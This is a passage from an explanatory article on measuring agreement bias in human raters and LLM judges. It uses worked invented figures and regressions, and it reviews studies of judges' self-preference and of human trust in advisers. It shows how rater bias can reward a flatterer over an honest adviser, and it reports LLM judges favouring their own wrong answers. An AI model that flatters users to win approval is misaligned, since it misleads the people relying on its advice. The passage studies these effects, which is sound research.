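| **Correct advice** | 85% approved | 65% approved | 20 points |
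| **Incorrect advice** | 55% approved | 30% approved | 25 points |
| **Difference** | 30 points | 35 points | |

The agreement gap is 22.5 points, the average of 20 and 25. The accuracy effect is 32.5 points, the average of 30 and 35. Some of the agreement gap may be justified, since even an unbiased rater rates advice she agrees with higher when she has good reason to trust her beliefs.

Comparing all congenial memos with all uncongenial ones would mix the effect of agreement with the effect of correctness. If these raters had been right 70% of the time, the difference would have been 35.5 points (76% against 40.5%), partly because more of the congenial memos would have been correct.

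### When wrong advice wins

On average, raters approved correct uncongenial advice 10 points more often than incorrect congenial advice (65% against 55%). This order would reverse if the accuracy effect fell below 22.5 points, which could happen if the memos contained less evidence.

Even with these figures, a rater who expected the wrong answer will often favour it over the correct one. If she judges the two memos independently, she approves only the correct one 29% of the time (0.65 × 0.45) and only the incorrect one 19% of the time (0.55 × 0.35). When she approves just one memo, it is therefore the incorrect one about 40% of the time.

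The damage is greater when approval decides which adviser to reward. Consider a flatterer who always says what the rater believes, and an honest adviser whose mistakes are unrelated to the rater's. Raters approve 70% of the flatterer's memos (the average of 85% and 55%), although only half are right. They approve 75% of the honest adviser's correct memos and 42.5% of the incorrect ones, so the honest adviser has to be right 85% of the time just to match the flatterer. When raters are right half the time, the general rule is

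accuracy needed to match a flatterer = ½ + agreement gap / (2 × accuracy effect).

If the gap is larger than the accuracy effect, the accuracy an honest adviser needs exceeds 100%, so no honest adviser can match the flatterer. The problem remains when raters are better informed. If they were right 70% of the time and approved memos at the same four rates, an honest adviser would need to be right 93% of the time to match a flatterer who was right 70% of the time.

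### The same calculation as a regression

Real data are messier than the table, because some raters approve nearly everything and some questions have more convincing memos. A regression estimates the same two effects while allowing for these differences. If "correct" and "congenial" each equal +½ when true and −½ when false, the invented data give

approval = 58.75 + 32.5 × correct + 22.5 × congenial − 5 × correct × congenial + rater + question + chance.

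The rater term is higher for people who approve more of everything, and the question term is higher for questions whose memos please everyone. If one memo on a question may be better written than the opposing memo, the researcher can add a term for each memo. The −5 means that agreement made 5 points less difference for correct advice than for incorrect advice. If the researcher uses 1 and 0 instead of +½ and −½, the number beside "congenial" becomes 25, the gap for incorrect advice only.

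The regression should also let the gap vary between raters and between questions, and treat both as samples from larger groups. Otherwise a few odd questions can produce a gap that looks like a general bias. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that when researchers ignore differences between the items they show people, adding participants raises the false positive rate, up to 100%.

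Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a similar regression to measure self-preference, an automated judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote itself. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias (own answers only).

In the illustration, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge scores its own answer at 0.65 and the other model's at 0.4. Each judge has its own sensitivity, so the regression doesn't assume that a judge that responds weakly to quality is like the rest. To measure the agreement gap instead, a researcher would replace the human score with the gold label and "own answers" with "congenial advice".

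Researchers often analyse yes-or-no approvals with logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. In the invented data, agreement multiplies the odds of approval by about 3.1 for correct advice and 2.9 for incorrect advice. The effect of agreement is slightly larger for correct advice when measured in odds, but smaller when measured in percentage points. A claim that raters are more biased about one kind of advice should hold on both scales.

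### How wrong labels create a gap

If some gold labels are wrong, even a rater who ignores whether a memo matches her beliefs can show a gap in approval between memos that match them and memos that don't. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong, and she approves correct memos 40 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, whatever she believed. Suppose also that her beliefs are right 70% of the time, so 70% of the memos that match them are correct, as are 30% of those that don't.

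In an example with 200 congenial memos, 140 are correct and 60 are incorrect. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, 21 correct memos are labelled incorrect and 9 incorrect memos are labelled correct. That leaves 128 memos labelled correct, of which 119 really are. If 60 of 200 uncongenial memos are correct, the same error rate leaves 72 labelled correct, of which 51 really are. The table shows how many memos in each cell are truly correct.

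| | Congenial advice | Uncongenial advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled correct** | 119 of 128 (93%) | 51 of 72 (71%) |
| **Labelled incorrect** | 21 of 72 (29%) | 9 of 128 (7%) |

In both rows, the share of truly correct memos is 22 points higher for congenial advice. A truly correct memo is 40 points more likely to be approved than an incorrect one, so the false gap is 0.22 × 40, or about 9 points. The gap arises because her beliefs are usually right, so a label that contradicts them is more likely to be a mistake. The measured accuracy effect also falls, from 40 points to about 26.

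A researcher who knows the error rate can run this calculation backwards. If the approval rates in the invented data came from raters who were right 70% of the time, and 15% of the labels were wrong, the true agreement gap would be about 11 points instead of 22.5, so the wrong labels would account for about half of the apparent effect.

If raters are right half the time, random label errors create no false gap, which is another reason to choose questions that split people evenly. The errors still shrink the accuracy effect, from 40 points to 28 in this example.

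Balance does not help if the labels share the raters' mistakes. This could happen if a panel of AI models wrote the labels and similar models did the rating. Suppose raters are right half the time, 15% of labels are wrong, and every wrong label matches the rater's view. The measured agreement gap would then be about 9 points smaller than the real one, because the wrong labels mark incorrect congenial memos as correct.

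*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends estimating how often an automated judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer, instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. For replicated findings, the label can also depend on which criterion researchers chose.

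### When inability looks like bias

The most awkward alternative explanation is that raters cannot judge advice on questions they got wrong. In the invented data, raters who were right about a yes-or-no question approved the correct memo 55 points more often than the incorrect one (85% against 30%). For raters who were wrong, the difference was only 10 points (65% against 55%). The agreement gap of 22.5 points is exactly half the difference between 55 and 10.

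The table therefore fits two explanations. Agreement may have swayed the raters, or they may have judged well on subjects they understood and poorly on the rest. For example, a rater with no agreement bias might approve 80% of correct memos and 30% of incorrect ones when she understands the subject. When she doesn't, she might get the question wrong and approve 55% of both. Her agreement gap would still be 25 points.

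Comparing different raters on the same question controls for any difficulty they all share, but raters who answered correctly may know more about the subject and so judge the memos better.

Researchers have faced the same problem when measuring self-preference, which resembles agreement bias because a model's own answer usually matches what it believes. Early studies counted how often a judge chose its own answer over another model's, which made judges that wrote better answers look biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the rate at which a panel of three other models chose the same answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so the judge had not overrated them. The panel was an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

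Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, replaced the panel with questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming that had known answers. They looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, then computed

harmful self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer / all such cases.

For Qwen2.5-72B, this was 86% in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. But Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that models that answered more questions correctly were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A judge may therefore be least reliable on the questions this measure uses.

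A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time and appear badly biased. Something like this seems to have happened in *Beyond the Surface*, where the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own answers 41.7 points more often than the panel did.

### A baseline from another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a way to separate self-preference from poor judgement. They kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior one from another model. A confused judge should do equally badly in both cases, while a judge that favours itself should do worse when the inferior answer is its own. For each question they computed

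excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer over the right one) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over the right one).

They averaged this difference over all the questions the judge got wrong, then divided the average by its standard error to test whether it was greater than zero. For any question that several other models had also failed, they averaged over those models' answers. They also showed each pair in both orders.

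The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B supported the coin-tossing explanation. On general instructions, it chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, using 16 models and nine data sets. Their abstract can be read as saying that the findings that remained significant account for 89.6% of the self-preference, but their introduction attributes that 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty. The detailed results support the introduction. In 50 of the 54 tests, each of which combines a judge with a data set, self-preference fell by an average of 89.6%. Including the other four, which involve news summaries, raises the average to 93.5%.

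These percentages understate the remaining bias. Some of the falls exceed 100% because some judges chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own, and these falls raise the average. In the same 50 tests, judges chose their own wrong answers 39% of the time on average, about 5 points more often than they chose other models' wrong answers. This excess was statistically significant in 28 of all 54 tests.

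The excess was also much larger for some capable models. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points in mathematics, based on only 20 wrong answers, and 19 points in general knowledge, based on only 50. The baseline removed most of the apparent self-preference, but it did not show that strong judges are fair to others.

### A matching control for agreement bias

The same idea works for agreement bias if a question has at least three possible answers. Suppose the city asks which of three districts, north, east or west, will record the largest fall in traffic, and the answer turns out to be north. Some raters expected east and others west. Each rater reads the correct memo and one incorrect memo, chosen at random, and says which is better. The researcher then computes

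excess = P(rater picks the wrong answer she expected over the right one) − P(rater picks the other wrong answer over the right one).

The figures below are invented.

| | Chose the east memo over the north memo | Chose the west memo over the north memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters who expected east** | 60% | 45% |
| **Raters who expected west** | 50% | 55% |

Raters who expected east preferred their own wrong answer by 15 points, and those who expected west preferred theirs by 5. Averaging these gives a bias of 10 points and cancels out the east memo's greater persuasiveness. Without the control, a researcher would see only that raters chose the wrong answer they expected 57.5% of the time. They also chose the other wrong answer 47.5% of the time, so most of their mistakes had nothing to do with agreement.

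Yes-or-no questions have no second wrong answer, so the comparison group has to be people who had no view on the answer but know about as much as the other raters. Suppose that, on the questions other raters got wrong, these people approve 70% of the correct memos and 50% of the incorrect ones. In the main data set, raters who were wrong approved 65% and 55%. Those raters' beliefs seem to have lowered approval of the correct memos by 5 points and raised approval of the incorrect ones by 5, which suggests an agreement gap of 10 points instead of 22.5. People with no view may also be less interested in the topic, so it is worth checking that they read just as carefully.

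The analogy with self-preference is imperfect, chiefly because two models that are both wrong often choose the same answer, so the baseline used by Roytburg and colleagues can cancel out the effects of both agreement and inability. In one check, they kept only answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own answer, and the results were broadly similar. That check can detect whether a judge prefers its own writing, but not whether it prefers answers that match its beliefs. The fall of about 90% is therefore not evidence that agreement bias is small.

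The control for agreement bias also does not remove preferences that the rater's beliefs justify, so the researcher still has to estimate the size of those preferences from the rater's usual accuracy and the probability the rater gave to each answer.

Finally, the rater should see no reminder of which answer was hers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that AI judges no longer favoured their own selections when they did not know who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered the score, even when the label was false.

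### How many questions a test needs

The agreement gap varies from question to question, so a test needs enough questions to average out that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two AI models that also works here. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive, a researcher needs

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance between questions + variance from raters) / effect².

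Suppose the true gap varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researcher wants to detect an average gap of 5 points. If there are enough raters to make their variance negligible, the formula gives 7.85 × 625 / 25, or about 196 questions.

That number is higher with fewer raters. The table assumes that different people rate each question, that half of them are on each side, and that they approve at the rates in the invented data.

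| Raters per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 324 |
| 20 | 260 |
| 100 | 209 |
| Unlimited | 196 |

Adding raters helps at first but cannot make up for having too few questions. With only 50 questions, even an unlimited number of raters could not reliably detect an average gap smaller than about 10 points. They would measure the gap on those 50 questions very precisely, but another 50 might give a different result.

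Extra questions also cannot replace raters. If the same raters answer every question and their individual gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points, the researcher needs more than 70 raters to detect an average gap of 5 points, however many questions there are.

A researcher can easily ask an automated judge the same question many times. Averaging the answers reduces the variation that comes from the judge answering differently each time, but not the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of variation. Averaging is still worthwhile because Wang found that the variation in a model's repeated answers was usually larger than the variation between questions when comparing two models on the same questions.

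Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten questions about the city's charge may all show a large gap because the charge is controversial. Miller recommends accounting for such groups when computing the standard error. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

### Comparing raters before and after a correction

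Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raters become fairer if they have to write down the best argument against their own view before scoring a memo. The most efficient test uses the same questions with and without this step, because some questions produce large gaps either way. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points in both conditions, and the two gaps correlate at 0.8 across questions, detecting a change of 5 points takes about 79 questions. Using different questions for the two conditions would take about 392 per condition. Both figures assume plenty of raters.

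People remember memos they have already scored, so it is better to randomly assign each human rater to only one condition. An automated judge can score memos in both conditions, in separate conversations.

If the same people have to take part before and after, the researcher should split the questions into two sets and swap their order for half the raters. An earlier study in India had found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing Bad News, a game about how misinformation spreads. But that study used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards for everyone, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) swapped the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant improvement (p = 0.63).

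Swapping the questions does not help if the researcher gives the correction only to the raters with the largest gaps. Some of those gaps were large by chance and would probably shrink without any correction. A comparison group chosen in the same way but given no correction would show this shrinkage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them shows how much the measure varies by chance.

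A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. The table compares the invented data with two possible results of a correction. In one, raters decide half their verdicts by coin toss, and in the other they pay less attention to whether they already agree with the advice.

| | Before | Half the verdicts random | Less attention to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct congenial advice | 85% | 67.5% | 80% |
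| Correct uncongenial advice | 65% | 57.5% | 69% |
| Incorrect congenial advice | 55% | 52.5% | 48% |
| Incorrect uncongenial advice | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| **Agreement gap** | 22.5 points | 11.25 points | 11.5 points |
| **Accuracy effect** | 32.5 points | 16.25 points | 32.5 points |
| **Accuracy an honest adviser needs to match a flatterer** | 85% | 85% | 68% |

Both corrections halve the gap, but tossing a coin also halves the accuracy effect. This leaves the flatterer's advantage unchanged, because the size of the gap relative to the accuracy effect is what matters when rewarding advisers. To show that a correction does no harm, the researcher should decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy would be acceptable and check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Failing to find a significant loss is not enough, because a small test could miss one.

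The gap can also shrink because raters become stricter about everything. If the odds of approval fell to a seventh in all four cells, the gap would drop from 22.5 points to about 16, although agreement would affect the odds as much as before. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a re-analysis of earlier Bad News experiments in which, with two exceptions, players had become more suspicious of all headlines without getting better at telling true from false. Scores on a scale allow a better check than yes-or-no approval because the researcher can compute how often a correct memo scores higher than an incorrect one. This frequency does not change if a rater marks everything more harshly but ranks the memos in the same order.

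Correcting a model's self-preference can also reverse its correct verdicts. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a small Llama model while it compared its own news summaries with another model's. The most effective versions reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the model had wrongly chosen its own summary, but also between 47% and 93% of those in which it had rightly chosen its own. Retraining the model reversed only 49% of the wrong verdicts, but just 11% of the right ones.

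Another proposed remedy, reasoning at length before deciding, looks less reliable once the baseline accounts for inability. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges who reasoned this way chose their own wrong answers less often. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning, the excess over their baseline fell from 23 points to 10 for Llama-3.3-70B in general knowledge and rose from 9 to 19 for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics.

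## What the tests show about people

Most experiments that come close to the four-cell layout use small tasks, such as judging which of two boxes contains more dots. A computer can play the adviser, and the researcher can set how often it is right and how often it agrees with the participant. Participants usually judge an adviser after a series of answers instead of rating single memos. The results are therefore indirect evidence about how an official would rate a memo, but they show how much people rely on agreement when they could have used accuracy.

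### Judging advisers without learning the answers

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) showed people two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which had more dots. Participants answered, said how confident they were, heard an adviser's answer and then answered again. The program kept adjusting the difficulty so that their first answers were right about 71% of the time.

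When the advisers' mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own, the more accurate advisers influenced participants more. In the first experiment, advisers who were right 80% of the time had more influence than those who were right 60% of the time, even among the 23 participants who got no feedback.

The second experiment, with 46 participants, separated agreement from accuracy. Each of four advisers was right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. The researchers produced these combinations by setting how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and how often when the participant was wrong.

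| Adviser | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreed often | 93% | 50% |
| Accurate, agreed less often | 79% | 17% |
| Inaccurate, agreed often | 79% | 83% |
| Inaccurate, agreed less often | 64% | 50% |

The inaccurate adviser that frequently agreed with participants is like a colleague who tends to make the same mistakes they do. It agreed slightly more often when participants were wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made them less confident.

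The 23 participants without feedback trusted the advisers who often agreed with them. Agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in their trust ratings, while accuracy had no detectable effect. Accurate advisers did shift participants' confidence in their answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones did (p = 0.05), but agreement had a larger effect on confidence than accuracy.

Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people without feedback use their own confidence as a substitute. People who are sure of their answer take disagreement as a sign that the adviser is wrong, but people who are guessing hold it against the adviser much less. A third experiment tested this on 48 people, using three advisers who were each right about 70% of the time and each agreed with the participant about 58% of the time. When participants answered correctly, one adviser agreed with them 80% of the time if they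 were confident and 60% if they were unsure. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time regardless of their confidence.

Participants without feedback trusted the adviser who agreed with them more often when they were confident over the one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. They also seemed to prefer the first adviser to the one who agreed more often when they were unsure, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.07). Participants with feedback rated the first adviser lowest of the three.

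Jaquiery and Yeung then tested which advisers people choose to hear from. In nine experiments with 360 participants, people saw a series of answers from each of two advisers, then repeatedly chose between them. Some did the dots task. Others dated twentieth-century events, such as the first four-minute mile, with or without feedback. The table shows how often they picked the first adviser named in each row, so 50% means no preference.

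| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| Agreed more over agreed less | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% (not significant) | 51% (not significant) | 17% |

In both tasks, people who got no feedback preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often. They preferred the more accurate adviser only in the dots task, where they had seen 60 answers from each adviser, compared with 15 in the dates task. Agreement was also a weaker sign of accuracy in the dates task. Participants were right only 59% of the time, so the more accurate adviser agreed with them only about 4 percentage points more often than the less accurate one.

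The bottom row is closest to the decisive comparison, and the result without feedback contradicted Jaquiery and Yeung's expectation. People who judged advisers purely by agreement would have picked the agreeing adviser, but participants had no preference on average. Individuals often did have a preference. Some always chose the accurate adviser, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest were spread across the range in between. An average near 50% can therefore hide many people who strongly favour agreement.

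The design of the dots task may explain part of this result. Both advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the questions she got right. They differed only on the questions she got wrong, where the accurate adviser agreed 20% of the time and the agreeing adviser 80%. People tend to be less confident on questions they get wrong, and Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that agreement may look suspicious to someone who knows she was guessing.

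### What changes when people learn the answers

Participants who received feedback in the dates task chose the accurate adviser over the agreeing one 83% of the time, the strongest preference in the nine experiments. The choice was fairly easy, since the accurate adviser was off by about 4 years on average and the agreeing adviser by about 16. Even so, the contrast with the groups that had no feedback is a reason to worry about questions whose answers never become known.

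It is less certain that feedback removes the preference for agreement altogether. When the two advisers were about equally accurate, the one who agreed more often got 52% of the picks from people with feedback and 63% from people without it. That difference could have been chance (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval for the 52% figure is 42% to 62%, so a moderate preference for agreement may have remained.

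Two smaller experiments suggest that some of the preference for agreement remains when people get feedback. In the second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, the 23 participants with feedback relied mainly on accuracy, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust. Agreement still accounted for about 6% (p = 0.02), even though it gave no further information about which advisers were accurate. The feedback was less direct than in the dates task, where a gold star marked the correct answer on the screen. Here, a tone sounded when a participant's own final answer was wrong, and the participant had to work out from that whether the adviser had been right.

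The other experiment directly tested how people credit a correct judgement they had disagreed with. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (2013), Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 people during a simulated stock market game. Participants predicted whether an asset would rise or fall on some turns, and on others bet a dollar on whether a particular person or computer algorithm would predict it correctly. They then saw the outcome. Each person and algorithm had a fixed chance of being right, so participants should have judged them only by their record.

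Participants used the record, but they also took agreement into account. After a person made a correct prediction, participants were more likely to bet on that person later if they had probably agreed with the prediction. Agreement had no such effect when an algorithm was correct. After incorrect predictions, participants were more forgiving if they had probably agreed, and this effect was larger for algorithms than for people. Boorman and colleagues found that the model that best matched the bets updated its estimate of an adviser twice, first when the adviser agreed or disagreed and again when the outcome appeared.

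Some of this may have been sensible, because nobody told participants that each adviser had a fixed chance of being right. A participant who thought the asset had a 70% chance of rising could reasonably regard a prediction of a rise as good even if the asset then fell, and attribute a correct prediction of a fall to luck. But that reasoning would apply equally to human advisers and algorithms, so it does not explain why participants treated them differently.

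The researchers also had to infer agreement, because participants did not state their own prediction when they bet on somebody else's. The statistical model they used matched 80% of the predictions participants did state. Mislabelling a fifth of the cases at random would shrink the measured effect of agreement to about 60% of its true size. The real effect may therefore be larger than measured, but its size is very uncertain with a sample of 25.

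### Advisers who share the rater's politics

An adviser can also resemble the rater without agreeing with her about the question being asked. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps", an invented category. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, for example that lowering the voting age would interest young people in politics. They saw how one of four advisers had answered each item and, for the shapes, who was right.

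The four advisers were computer programs that participants thought were other people. Two gave the same political answers as the participant 80% of the time, and the other two did so 20% of the time. In each pair, one adviser answered correctly for 80% of the shapes and the other for half. Participants then chose which adviser to hear from about new shapes, believing that good performance could raise their pay. With no preference, they would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time.

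| Adviser | Chosen, experiment 1 | Competence rating out of 100 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Competence rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33% | 75 | 33% | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30% | 69 | 27% | 67 |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24% | 63 | 23% | 62 |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13% | 56 | 18% | 58 |

In both experiments, participants rated a politically like-minded adviser who did no better than a coin toss as more competent than an accurate adviser with different politics. The ratings break down like the four-cell table, with political similarity in place of congeniality. In the first experiment, similarity raised ratings by 12.5 points and accuracy by 6.5, which gives the inaccurate adviser a 6-point advantage. The result for choices is weaker, since participants chose the inaccurate like-minded adviser significantly more often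 than the accurate one with different politics in the first experiment (p = 0.038) but not in the second (p = 0.11).

These figures measure similarity to the adviser, not agreement with the advice. All four advisers agreed with participants on about half the shapes, so agreement on the task could not have caused the preference. The result supports hiding the adviser's identity, but it does not show how people would rate an anonymous memo that contradicts them.

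The sample may also exaggerate the effect. Marks and colleagues kept only participants who could reliably say which advisers were more similar to them, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. They did not require participants to have noticed which advisers were accurate. Participants who had paid more attention to the politics than to the shapes could therefore pass, while those who had done the opposite could not.

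The researchers also measured how often participants changed their answer when an adviser disagreed. In the first experiment, participants did so 58% of the time with the accurate adviser who had different politics, and 57% with the like-minded adviser whose accuracy was at chance. In the second, the figures were 52% and 45%. The accurate adviser was therefore at least as persuasive, even though participants had rated that adviser less competent. These comparisons are hard to interpret because participants had chosen whom to hear from on each shape.

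Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated*, avoided that problem by assigning the adviser at random. They asked 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans to rate the accuracy of ten non-political headlines on a seven-point scale. Participants then saw a rating from either a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, and rated the headline again. Both advisers gave the same rating, which always equalled the average from three professional fact-checkers, so following it completely was the best response.

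Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican, by about a quarter of a point for someone who started two points away from the advice. Republicans treated the two sources alike. The experiment took place in January and February 2021, around the change of president, and the labels named the candidates, so the result for Democrats might differ at another time.

Zhang and Rand tested whether participants disliked taking advice from the other party or thought the other party less able. If dislike was the cause, a larger reward for accuracy should have made people more willing to take the advice. Raising the maximum bonus for the second rating from one cent to ten dollars did not narrow the gap. Democrats also said that Democrats were better at the task, although the two parties' initial ratings were equally accurate, and a larger bonus for a correct answer did not change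 that view.

The evidence therefore favours a sincere but mistaken belief about competence over dislike as the explanation. This belief still biases people, since the two groups' accuracy did not justify treating them differently, but it may be easier to correct than dislike. Participants became about 19 percentage points more confident in the other party when they learned it had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and moved about 12 points in favour of their own party when they learned it had done better. Zhang and Rand did not test whether these changes in belief affected how much advice people took, and they accept that ten dollars may have been too little to overcome a strong dislike. Their result also concerns beliefs about who is competent, whereas Thaler's experiment found motivated reasoning about the content of political messages.

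People also favour advice from those who are like them in ways other than politics. In *Information Resonance* (Malmendier, Oprea and Veldkamp, 2026), 300 people chose between pairs of charities, books, investments and true-or-false answers. A stranger had recommended each option, and participants knew one fact about each stranger, such as a preference for Coke or Pepsi. They picked the option recommended by the person like them about 65% of the time. Shared beliefs had the strongest effect (about 70%) and shared personality traits the weakest (59%), while a shared soft drink preference mattered roughly as much as a shared political party.

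Malmendier and colleagues deliberately used pairs of similar options, so participants had little else to base their choice on. There is also no right answer about which novel to read. Following the fellow Coke drinker may have been a harmless way to break a tie, and the experiment does not show that people would still follow that adviser if they had good evidence that the other was better.

### Politicians reading evidence

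*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports survey experiments testing whether the existing attitudes of 954 Danish politicians affected their ability to interpret information correctly. Politicians often have to interpret evidence themselves instead of deciding which adviser to trust, so this task is closer to the work of policy officials than one with dots or shapes. It is also a stricter test than asking whether evidence is convincing, because a person can read figures correctly and still doubt that they are true.

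The researchers correctly expected politicians to reject evidence that contradicted their attitudes, but were wrong to expect that more evidence would weaken this tendency. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, reported that politicians who received more evidence held to their attitudes more firmly. They still think that evidence eventually changes political attitudes, since few Danish politicians could deny clear facts for years and stay credible, but a survey experiment cannot test this.

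Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern in all three cases it tested, and largely the same results among ordinary voters. The politicians' experience of public decisions does not seem to have protected them. This suggests that, in a test of agreement bias, adding evidence to a memo may not be enough to make raters recognise when the memo is correct.

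### An experiment in which agreement hardly mattered

The clearest contrary result comes from an experiment in Toulouse. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) had 307 participants guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, most of them green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser named a colour. It was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The first piece of advice in each round was free. Participants then decided whether to buy advice from the same adviser about a second ball, without knowing whether the first advice was correct.

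With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. By the calculation used for the official and the memo, an unbiased participant should put the probability that the adviser is perfect at 58.3% after "green" and 37.5% after "blue", a gap of about 21 points. With six green balls, the gap should be about 10 points. The researchers asked 99 of the participants for this probability directly. With seven green balls, their estimates were on average only 4.8 points higher after "green" than after "blue", and with six there was no significant difference. About half of the participants did not adjust their estimate. People in this experiment gave agreement less weight than it deserved, which is the opposite of agreement bias.

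Agreement had no apparent effect on demand for advice either. With seven green balls, it was worth buying more advice only if the adviser had said "green", but participants bought about as often after "blue". The first advice also did not affect how much they were willing to pay. These results challenge a popular theory among economists that advisers can win future business by confirming what clients already expect.

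The purchases are weaker evidence than the stated beliefs, because they were unrelated to how good participants thought the adviser was. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22% and 34% of participants either bought all the advice or never bought any. Many of the others repeated their previous decision if their last guess had been right, although every round had a new adviser. If people buy advice out of habit, their purchases won't show whether they favour advisers who agree with them. The stated beliefs are also limited as evidence, because Bregolin and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate ones.

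### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that the expected colour in Toulouse was not really the participants' own opinion. The experimenters told everyone how many balls were green, so an adviser who said "blue" contradicted a fact about the jar rather than a person's judgement. Bregolin and colleagues contrast their result with a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched their own view of the best investment strategy. The dots task was as free of politics as the coloured balls, but its participants had to form a judgement and commit to it before they heard the adviser, and that commitment may be what matters.

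The experiments also differed in how easily people could notice agreement and accuracy. In the table, "matching" means giving the same political answers in the first row, giving the same answer on the task in the next two, and naming the more likely colour in the last.

| Experiment | Answers seen from each adviser | Difference in accuracy between advisers | Difference in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
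| Marks and colleagues | 20 | 30 points | 60 points |
| Pescetelli and Yeung, second experiment | 100 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Jaquiery and Yeung, dots, agreeing or accurate | 60 | 17 points | 17 points |
| Bregolin and colleagues | 1 | 50 points | 10 or 20 points |

In the experiment on blaps, the advisers differed twice as much in their politics as in their accuracy, which makes it less surprising that political similarity affected the ratings about twice as much as accuracy did. With a smaller political difference or a larger difference in accuracy, the accurate adviser with different politics might have come out ahead. The Toulouse participants had to judge each adviser from a single piece of advice, and they may not have realised that it was informative. Someone who hears an adviser agree dozens of times can form an impression without calculating anything.

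Results also depend on whether a test measures people's ratings of an adviser or their responses to the advice. The same participants could rate an inaccurate adviser as more competent than an accurate one, yet be persuaded by the accurate one at least as often. Without feedback, trust ratings in the dots task did not reflect accuracy, but changes in confidence did. A company that collects only ratings could therefore find more favouritism towards agreement than one that measures how people use the advice.

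Advisers in the dots task give answers without reasons, so agreement may matter less when people rate a full memo. But the Danish politicians had the evidence in front of them and their attitudes still affected how they read it, so it would be risky to rely on that.

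## What the tests show about AI preference data and automated judges

Preference data rarely includes what the raters believed, so researchers looking for agreement bias use the opinion in the user's message as a stand-in. This works best when the rater also wrote the message.

### Early evidence

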